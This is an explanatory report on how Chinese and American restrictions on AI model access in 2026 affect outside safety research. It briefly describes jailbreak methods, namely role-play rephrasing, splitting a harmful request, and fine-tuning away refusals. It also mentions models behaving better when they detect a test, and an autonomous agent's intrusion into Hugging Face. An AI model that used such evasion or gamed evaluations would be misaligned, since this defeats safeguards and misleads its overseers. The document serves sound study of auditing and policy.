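# How National Restrictions on Open-Weight Downloads Affect Independent AI Safety Research

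## Open weights and what outside researchers do with them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it, and the developer has little control over what they do. Researchers outside the AI companies use these downloads to study how models work, how they fail and what they could help someone do. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and in October 2026 China proposed export controls on the weights of its largest models, with easier treatment for open releases. How much such a rule would harm safety research depends on how much of that research needs the weights and how much could be done just as well by using the models over the internet.

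### What a download contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. In simplified form, each layer multiplies the incoming list x by a table of weights W and applies a fixed function f to the product, which gives a new list h = f(Wx). The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts over. The weights stay the same whatever the user types, while the lists h, which researchers call activations, change with every input.

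Developers give a model's size in parameters, which for practical purposes means the number of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's launch post. At two bytes each, a usual format in training, they fill about 5.56 terabytes, and just holding them would take more than 70 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) puts the download at only 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot must have stored most of the numbers at lower precision. Even the smaller version fills some twenty such chips before it processes any text, so few university groups can run K3 on their own machines, although anyone may download it.

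A download normally includes the weights, a description of the model's layers, the table for splitting text into tokens, and a licence. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, with a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure software. Moonshot did not disclose how many chips it used for the main training run, what kind they were, or how much text it trained the model on.

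Open weights differ from open-source software in what they let people rebuild. Anyone who has a program's source code, the text that programmers write, can read it and rebuild the program. Weights are more like the finished program. People can run them, and a skilled person can alter them, but they don't include the data and code used to train the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well. Few developers release both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for software, and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. The American institute Ai2 (2026) does publish its training data. The chipmaker Nvidia released data and code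 with its Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, though Lambert notes that Nvidia's data releases for the Nemotron models are incomplete. The newsletter Interconnects points out that MIT and Apache, two licences that developers often attach to open models, are software licences that do not really apply to weights.

The missing training data limits safety research. A researcher who finds a strange behaviour in K3 can trace it to particular layers but cannot look up the training texts that caused it.

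Claude and GPT, by contrast, are available only through an API, which lets users send and receive text while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can log or filter the traffic, replace the model or close the account. A model is sometimes described as open before its weights are available. 财新网's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026) described K3 as the largest open-weight model on 17 July, ten days before Moonshot put the weights online.

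### Levels of access

Between the API and the download lie some intermediate arrangements, and what a researcher can find out changes at each step.

- With outputs only, often called black-box access, a researcher can score the model's answers on a test and hunt for prompts that make it misbehave.
- With outputs and token probabilities, the researcher also sees how likely the model thought each candidate token was, and so how close a refusal came to being an answer.
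- With fine-tuning through an API, the researcher uploads new examples, the provider trains a copy on them, and the researcher can test how well the safeguards survive. The provider chooses the training method, may screen the examples, and keeps the resulting weights.
- With the full weights, the researcher can do all of this by any method, read and edit the activations, and keep a fixed copy that nobody can alter or withdraw.

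Researchers with the full weights can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. Fine-tuning uses gradients, as do many of the strongest automated attacks.

Safety researchers use open weights in three main ways. The first is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. For example, testing whether a model represents a claim as false even while agreeing with the user who made it requires access to the model's activations, not just its outputs. A researcher records the activations as the model processes thousands of true and false sentences, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier can sort sentences it has never seen, the model carries information about truth internally, and the researcher can then edit those activations to see whether the model's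 answers change.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail. If a model refuses a request for a nerve-agent recipe, a tester might rephrase the request as dialogue in a play or split it into ten harmless-looking questions. Both methods require only API access. With the weights, the tester can also fine-tune the model on a few hundred compliant answers and see whether it still refuses anything, which a malicious user would try first.

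Outside researchers can use open weights to evaluate a model, which means measuring its performance on a set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI describes a recent example on its page *Open-weight models*. Software projects often publish the code for a security fix before the repaired version reaches users, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw from the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could do this for the Firefox browser, producing working one-click exploits for six releases.

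Some outside researchers need open models as tools more than as objects of study. In 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Its staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

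### The argument over black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the early case for why access matters in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Outside auditors of leading models had mostly relied on querying them and studying the answers. White-box access, which includes the weights and internal activity, lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, data and the developer's own test results, and they argued that technical and legal safeguards could keep the security risk small.

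Although one bad answer proves that a model can fail, a thousand good answers are only weak evidence that it won't, because the possible prompts are endless. An auditor who can use the model's gradients searches those prompts far more efficiently, so when that auditor finds no failures, the result is stronger evidence.

Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended black-box access as the minimum that any audit should have. Queries are easy to repeat, work the same way whatever the model's design, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it does not contradict the view that black-box access alone is insufficient.

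*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That seems too strong, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test, and a provider can change the model a week later. The claim is partly right, though. A downloaded model lacks the filters and instructions of a commercial product, so a study of the weights alone may misjudge what customers encounter. An auditor should query the product to find out whether it does harm today, but needs the weights, or something close to them, to find out what the model could do once somebody has removed its refusals. Auditors can't put off that second question for an open-weight model, since anybody with the hardware can remove the refusals.

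### Who counts as independent

Independent safety research here means the study of a model's risks by people who don't work for or answer to its developer. This definition is easy to apply to a university group with its own funding, but harder to apply in other cases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, found that many leading models perform differently in its tests than in their developers' reports. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls this "independent verification". That is a fair description of the Center's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because the Center has no obligations to DeepSeek. But the Center belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so a reader in Beijing will not take its findings as neutral. With American developers, the concern is leniency, because an institute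 that depends on a company's goodwill for early access to its next model has some reason to be tactful about the current one.

A contractor paid by the developer fails the test, however good the work, because the client typically sets the scope and can decline to hire the firm again. A contract that guarantees the right to publish helps, but the client can still decline to rehire the firm. A rival company passes the test. Engineers at Alibaba who probe a Moonshot model don't report to anyone at Moonshot, and they have an obvious motive to find something wrong.

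Independence here means freedom from the developer's control, which does not guarantee good faith. Open weights partly compensate for this by making results easier to check. If a rival or a government publishes an alarming result about a downloadable model, a third party can download the same file and repeat the experiment. A result obtained through an API is harder to check because the provider may have changed the model since. The form of access can also affect independence itself. A company can end an academic's study of its closed model by closing the academic's account, even if the academic works for no company.

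### Where the large open models come from

Size is a crude measure of a model, but it is the one on which origins differ most sharply.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | China | 2.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 1.6 trillion |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | United States | 952 billion |
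| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | United States | about 550 billion |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | United States | 400 billion |

Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights on 13 August 2026, the first time it had made a flagship model of that tier open-weight, according to Lv (2026) in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

The most systematic count of open models is *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026). 华尔街见闻 (2026) reports its figures for January to July in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The largest Chinese open model of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion.

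The American maximum should probably be higher for at least one month. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) records that Arcee AI began releasing its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large on 27 January, and the Hugging Face report lists the model among the American originals. The gap would remain after this correction, since 400 billion is still well below the lowest Chinese monthly figure. Chinese developers were already ahead in December 2025, when Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 models from five of them above the best American open model on a public leaderboard. Meta returned to open weights with a model it released in August 2026.

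Hugging Face's data, which cover activity on its own site, show that models with under one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for 1 percent. Plenty of safety research also uses small models, but studying dangerous capabilities requires models that have them, and large releases matter for that work. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), the company's autumn report found that leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones on some benchmarks after two to five months.

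Chinese companies had commercial reasons for giving all this away, and official encouragement. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) says China has gone "all in" on openness. Meinhardt and colleagues, more cautiously, give government support a substantial role but warn that it is not guaranteed to last. American developers now rely on Chinese models too. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed, converted or adapted to different chips.

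## How states restrict access: the Chinese and American measures of 2026

Two governments can stop a researcher from downloading a foreign model. The developer's government can block its export, and the researcher's own can block its import. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on the country's largest models. The two measures take almost opposite things away from a researcher abroad.

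### What a restriction can cover

Here, a national restriction is any state measure that keeps people in one country from obtaining or using a model made in another. The answers to four questions determine most of its effect on research.

- Does it stop models from leaving or from entering? An export control mainly binds the developer. An import ban binds the researcher, who may face a penalty for the download itself.
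- Does it cover only the weights, or online service too? If API access survives, researchers abroad lose only the work that needs the weights.
- Does it turn on nationality or on location? A rule about nationality reaches a foreign doctoral student inside a domestic laboratory. A rule about location does not, though it may stop a citizen who works abroad.
- Does it reach models already published? If not, current studies go on, and the damage grows slowly as the available models age.

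The table applies these questions to the Chinese draft, the American order, an earlier American rule that never took full effect, and a proposed American import ban.

| Measure | Direction | What it covers | Who loses access | Models already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Out of China | Transfers of restricted models, but not API service | Recipients outside China | Outside the rule |
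| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Out to foreigners | Any use, including through the API | Foreign nationals | None, since both models were closed |
| US AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Out of the US | Weights of advanced closed models | Foreign destinations, with exceptions for allies | Outside the rule |
| US import ban on Chinese models | Into the US | Depends on the wording | Anyone in the US | Possibly included |

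### The talks of June and July

Chinese officials began closed-door talks about foreign access to the country's best models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which also involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the maker of the GLM models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

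Reuters reported the talks on 7 July. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), summarising that report, noted that the restrictions might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. Officials were also considering whether to make the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, and whether to restrict funding for AI start-ups. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks touched on unreleased models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times reported two weeks later that the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs.

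A takeover helped prompt the Chinese measures. The makers of Manus, an AI agent, developed it in China and moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025 (Rong, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for between 2 and 2.5 billion dollars. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. According to Rong, the government wanted a rule that would settle in advance which technologies may not leave the country, so that it would not have to undo finished deals.

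Companies had some influence on the draft. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two Beijing lawyers who joined the discussions. They recalled that the drafters kept adjusting the AI thresholds over several months as the industry developed, and that the draft included many of the companies' requests. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in making the process look considerate, but the October draft is much more lenient toward open releases than July's strictest option, which would have ended foreign downloads of the best new Chinese models.

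### A draft and a duty

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published the proposal in Announcement No. 48 of 2026 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). The announcement contains a draft that is not yet binding and a registration requirement that took effect the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates it into English, describes one list of technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances and a much longer list of those that face unspecified "restrictions". Other laws set out how officials review exports on the longer list. The draft would put 14 of the additions on the banned list and 26 on the restricted one.

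The public could comment until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the controls as proposed. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the thresholds could still change.

The registration duty runs until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must register on the ministry's online system, even if the export had begun before 16 October and was still under way. MOFCOM lists four situations that trigger the duty:

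- a transfer of ownership abroad, such as the sale of intellectual property;
- a licence that lets someone abroad use technology held in China;
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands, as the Manus sale would have done;
- any other case that the ministry names in a notice.

The announcement describes no approval step or waiting period, so registration is not a licence. The ministry told reporters that exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty to register covers their technology (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

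This procedure is an awkward fit for open releases. A company that posts weights under a worldwide open licence is plausibly licensing its technology to people abroad, so it should register. But it must state the recipient, destination country and expected price on the form, and a public upload has no particular recipient, goes to every country and is free. The announcement doesn't explain how companies should fill in these fields.

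At least two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have apparently registered without trouble and completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian late on 22 October. The whole process therefore took them six days at most. That is encouraging for researchers who depend on new releases, but the post does not name the models, and if they were small, researchers could infer little about how the ministry will treat large ones. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

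Translation has made the episode look more significant than it was. The English version that Stan quotes says the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", and the headline says they were cleared to go abroad. The Chinese sentence mentions completed formalities and releases, but no grant of rights. The interim duty requires only registration, so there was no approval to obtain.

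### Which models the draft restricts

The numerical thresholds stand in an annex to the announcement. By Rong's account, a large model falls on the restricted list if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

Training data can also bring a model under the rule, whatever its size. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive class for national security, and restrict models trained on "important data", the class below it. Outsiders can't check whether a model meets this test, because Chinese developers don't publish their training data.

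The draft names no models, as Chan (2026) points out in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, but it clearly covers some. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the world's top ten, which is enough for the draft to cover it.

The parameter test is the only one of the three that an outsider can check, since anyone with the model's files can count its parameters. It is also easy to avoid, because a developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and lose little. The ranking test would probably cover that model anyway, but neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian specifies which ranking counts, and leaderboards rank models differently. A model can also drop out of the top ten without changing, because competitors have released better ones.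 A developer planning a release six months ahead therefore can't know whether the model will need a licence.

The compute test is much harder to meet than the parameter test, at least for the way Chinese companies now build large models. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to run the model on a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Active parameters are those that the model uses for a given token. In many large models each token passes through only a small part of the network, so N is far below the total.

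Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, a fifth more than the parameter test requires. Because 95 billion of them are active for each token, training takes about 6 × 95 billion = 5.7 × 10^11 operations per token. To reach the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have had to train the model on roughly 175 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which would bring Qwen3.8-Max to about 2 × 10^25 operations, one-fifth of the threshold. If every parameter were active for every token, about 7 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach it.

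So whether a model built this way is covered depends almost entirely on the parameter and ranking tests. The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers add after the main training run, and it needs a token count that many developers, including Moonshot, keep secret. Under the interim duty, at least, only the developer does the calculation, and nobody outside can check it.

### What a researcher abroad could still get

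How China treats a model on the restricted list depends on how the model leaves the country. In its answers to reporters, the ministry said the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. It then classified the usual ways of offering a model abroad, which the table lists as forms of access for a researcher in another country.

| Form of access | Treatment of a restricted model |
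|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| API, app, website or rented online software | Outside the controls |
| Light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Joint research that uses resources abroad | Automatic licence |
| Private copy on a foreign organisation's machines | Export that needs a licence |

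The ministry grants an automatic licence on application, without reviewing the individual case. CCTV News reports that the ministry describes it with a four-character phrase meaning roughly "file and ship". According to the subheading of Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models already open-sourced stay outside the rules, and future open releases can receive the automatic licence.

If the ministry applies the draft as written, safety researchers abroad will notice little, because the next Kimi or Qwen will still appear online after paperwork in Beijing. But the ministry would gain some control over when models are published, which companies alone decided before October. It would learn of large releases beforehand and could stop granting licences automatically. The ministry has promised to keep adjusting the catalogue and to remove technologies that have fallen behind, which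 would loosen the controls, though it could use the same procedure to tighten them. Companies that expect tighter controls might also hold models back without being ordered to, and there would be no public record of those decisions.

The automatic licence probably also has a limit, because it can only apply to what the ministry is able to license. One of the lawyers Yuyuan Tantian quotes confirmed that banned technologies cannot be exported at all once the catalogue takes effect, while companies can apply for permission to export restricted ones. A model trained on core data therefore presumably could not be released openly.

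Under the rule in the table's last row, a Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to give a private copy of its largest model to one safety institute in London or Singapore, even though it could release the same model to the entire world with an automatic licence. Careful developers sometimes want to share a model privately before its release so that testers can find problems while the developer can still fix them. An auditor who wanted white-box access to a closed model such as ERNIE 5.0 would face the same obstacle. Such a test might qualify as joint research, which has its own automatic licence, but the ministry's examples don't make this clear.

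The ministry also promised easier treatment for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. A safety institute in a member state might therefore get a private copy more easily than one elsewhere. The draft would then be slightly less neutral between countries than the ministry implied when it said the draft targets none of them.

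Yuyuan Tantian defended open weights on grounds that a Western safety researcher could also have given. It argued that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but assessing its risks does not require training it again, so many more institutions and governments can test models and reproduce each other's safety findings. It added that once the weights are open, researchers everywhere can build safety tools at fairly low cost. This argument supports the automatic licence and counts equally against any later decision to withhold it, but the post is only semi-official and does not bind the ministry.

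### Malicious code, vulnerability discovery and agents

Two of the new items directly concern security research. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The ministry justified the ban by saying that non-state groups or malicious actors could use such code against critical infrastructure, military systems or government networks. There was already evidence for this concern, as RANE had noted in July that Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

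The ministry named both items in its public answers but did not say whether they cover general-purpose models. Zhipu sells GLM 5.3 as a model for writing code and doing office work, for example, but it can also turn the published fix for a browser flaw into a working attack. If the items cover only specialised tools, they will hardly affect researchers who study Chinese models. If they also cover general models with the same skill, the most capable Chinese models would fall under a restriction, or even the ban, because of the abilities that evaluators most want to measure.

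The effect could come sooner for Chinese security researchers. A university group in Shanghai that built an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities might need a licence before sharing it privately with partners in Europe. The group could instead publish the tool under the automatic licence for open releases, but then attackers would get it too.

The draft also restricts some of the software that turns a model into an agent, a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps. Under the thresholds Rong lists, an agent technology is restricted if, for instance, it can split a task into a chain of 20 or more subtasks with at least 80 percent accuracy and achieve at least 90 percent success on the subtasks. Technology that can coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools, is also restricted if it meets further accuracy conditions. Agents built mainly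 for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work are on the banned list instead.

This matters because evaluators test dangerous capabilities mostly by letting a model act as an agent. A foreign laboratory that had a Chinese model's weights but not the developer's agent software would write its own or use a Western substitute, and might underestimate what the model can do with the original software. The draft's remaining AI items, on chip design and on clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips, have little to do with studying a finished model.

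### The American order of 12 June

The American measures, by contrast, restricted the use of models rather than downloads. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department acted to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Accounts differ on the legal form. Chan writes that the department "asked" Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, while RANE says it imposed export controls. Anthropic treated the measure as binding and shut both models down worldwide. The restrictions ended around 1 July.

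The worldwide shutdown probably happened because the rule restricted access by nationality. A provider can see where an account's payments and internet traffic come from, but not the user's citizenship, so it cannot distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one. Unless it checks passports, it can comply only by closing the service to everyone, including Americans.

The bar on foreign nationals did not exempt foreign evaluators, and the shutdown would have ended their ordinary API access along with everyone else's. Some may have kept access through a separate testing agreement with Anthropic. Chan does not mention evaluators, and there is no public evidence that the order stopped any particular foreign study. A tester partway through a series of measurements in mid-June would at least have had to wait.

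The order is weak evidence about restrictions on open weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closed models, so there were no downloads to stop and no copies abroad. Three weeks is also too short for a loss of research to show in publications. The order does bear on whether API access can replace the weights, because it cut off API access to both models within days. Had they been open-weight, anyone who already had a copy could have kept working. The Chinese draft leaves API access to restricted models untouched, but Beijing could still interrupt black-box research on them with a measure like the June order, which targeted named models rather than setting a general rule.

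### Published weights in American law

The Export Administration Regulations, the US Commerce Department's rules for civilian and dual-use goods and technology, do not cover published software and technical information, apart from some encryption software. Material counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. A company in California that posts its weights online therefore needs no export licence under these rules, even though people in China will download them. The weights might not count as published, however, if the model's terms forbid users to share them.

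The one general American rule on weights followed this principle. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 created an export control for the weights of certain advanced closed models that could have both civilian and military uses, according to *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese translation from CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Its compute threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Chinese draft. The rule did not cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

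Both the Chinese draft and the American rules thus treat published weights as beyond control, but they differ on the act of publishing. In the United States, a developer can publish a model without any obligation to the export authorities. Under the Chinese draft, publishing a restricted model counts as an export, so the developer needs a licence, even if it is granted automatically.

Both countries treat unpublished weights differently from published ones. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If Washington again controlled the weights of closed models, a laboratory with private access to them might have to deny that access to some of its foreign staff, though the same staff could work on any open-weight model without a licence.

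### American limits on Chinese models

The US government can also restrict Americans' access to models released abroad. It has several ways to do this, and they differ greatly in how they would affect an American laboratory that wants to study a Chinese model.

The Entity List is the best-known American measure, but it has little effect on downloads of Chinese models. It names foreign organisations to which nobody may send American goods or technology without a licence. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025, but Americans can still download its models because the list restricts only what people send to the company. Hugging Face, based in New York, ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers in 2026 to analyse the attack on its systems. A laboratory would need to take more care when sending information to Zhipu, because a private report containing controlled technical details could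 require a licence, while a published paper would not. The list may therefore discourage researchers from privately warning a Chinese developer about a flaw before they publish it, which is normal courtesy in computer security.

Procurement bans prohibit federal agencies from buying or using certain products. Congress imposed one on TikTok in 2022 for government devices, with an exception for security researchers, and members have since proposed similar bans on DeepSeek and on Chinese AI generally. Such a ban would apply to national laboratories, and to contractors if it extended to federal contracts, but not to a university that pays for its own computers. It would also apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department whose tests of DeepSeek's models are among the few that any government has published. Without an exception for testing, the center would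 have to stop its work on the banned models.

Disclosure rules would require companies to tell customers or regulators when a product runs on a Chinese model. They would place almost no burden on research laboratories and might help them. Many American models are adapted from Chinese ones and may inherit their weaknesses. A researcher who finds a hidden flaw in a Qwen model currently has to guess which American products are built on that model, or rely on companies that choose to disclose it.

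Only a ban on import or use would put the laboratory's own download at risk. The Commerce Department has some power to impose one under a 2019 executive order, which lets it prohibit dealings in information technology from countries that it classes as foreign adversaries. It used that power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The effect of such a ban on research would depend on its terms. If it covered only commercial supply, cloud companies would stop offering Chinese models, but a professor might still lawfully download the free files from a public website. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader bill that would prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China. On a plain reading, that would include a free download for a safety test. The bill would also leave unclear what a laboratory should do with Chinese weights already on its disks.

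## Copies already abroad and substitutes from other countries

Short of an import ban as broad as Hawley's, none of these measures would take away the models that researchers abroad already have. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts downloaded weights, which the developer can't take back, with the Huawei network equipment that the United States is still paying to remove. In Sharma's view, countries that adopt Chinese models still depend on getting the next release.

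### Why old copies survive

A Chinese developer ordered to withdraw a model could delete it from its own Hugging Face page, but not from university disks, cloud companies' servers or other people's pages. In April 2024, Microsoft took down WizardLM-2 soon after release because its researchers had skipped a required toxicity test, but users who had already downloaded the model put copies back online.

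Licences rarely help a developer withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of 21 open models, lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Alibaba's own licence for the 72-billion version. Apache's copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable, so Alibaba can't cancel it for users who keep to the terms. A company's own licence may give it more room to withdraw a model, but the company would struggle to enforce the withdrawal against thousands of foreign laboratories.

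Closed models disappear much more easily, even without government action. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34 percent relied on at least one version that the provider had since shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official interface.

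Access to the largest open models is less secure than access to small ones, because fewer people keep copies and few can run them. Many researchers rent access instead. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, queried even its open-weight models through a hosting company, Together AI. Hosts drop models that customers no longer pay for, so a researcher without hardware can lose access to an old model even though the file still exists. The files are cheap to store. Kimi K3, for example, fits on a single 2-terabyte drive. A safety institute that worries about a cut-off could download the large Chinese models now. It should also record each file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents, so that it can later check whether a copy has been altered.

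### How a copy ages

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open model is behind the closed frontier by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. Moonshot put its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its API on 23 October, a week after China published its draft, and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on 4 November, when the model was 64 days behind the frontier. By 3 December, the unchanged model was 93 days behind.

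A frozen copy always ages like this. If it starts L₀ days behind, then after t days its lag is

L(t) = L₀ + t

A copy of K3.1 Pro would therefore be 93 + 365 = 458 days behind in December 2027, or about fifteen months.

For safety research, changes in behaviour between versions may matter more than the lost capability. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and reports a median violation rate of 23.7 percent for closed models, but 93.3 percent for an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That version would be a very poor guide to how today's closed models behave. Researchers also cannot correct for a model's age by assuming steady improvement. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents built on twelve models and found that newer versions were safer in some families, by amounts that varied from family to family.

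### What carries over to newer models

Old copies would remain more useful if findings about them also held for their successors. Trott (2025) tested this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, using Pythia, a set of small open research models. Developers trained several versions of each Pythia model on the same data from different random starting values, and saved copies during training. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and Trott looked for heads that concentrate on the token immediately before the current one.

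Such heads appeared in all four sizes tested, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger. Their position in the network varied much more than their timing. So a researcher who finds a head of this kind in one model can expect to find one in another, but will have to locate it again. The evidence is narrow, since the biggest of these models is several thousand times smaller than Kimi K3 and all were trained on the same text.

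Attention to the previous token is also an easy case, because it helps any model predict the next one. Behaviour that depends on a developer's choices is less likely to carry over from one model to another. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work showing that GPT-2 and Llama 2 encode bias differently and respond differently when researchers intervene on their internals. This is discouraging for safety research, which often aims to find an intervention that works.

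Larger models are also harder to study. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that most detailed interpretability work has used small and mid-sized models on narrow tasks. Above about 70 billion parameters, there are too many combinations of components to check by hand, and each component may carry more unrelated features at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that as models grow, researchers' understanding of them may fall further behind their capabilities.

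### Any capable model, or one in particular

Trott borrows a distinction from the older sciences between nomothetic research, which looks for general rules, and idiographic research, which describes a single case. Researchers can apply this distinction to an AI safety study by asking whether it would still answer its question if they swapped the model for another of similar ability.

Substitutes from other countries are useful for studying how models work in general, but nearly useless for studying a particular model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), an interpretability study of how models represent safety and language identity, uses Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and another model of that size could take Qwen's place. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into working exploits, and no other model could have been substituted because the point was to learn what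 GLM 5.3 can do.

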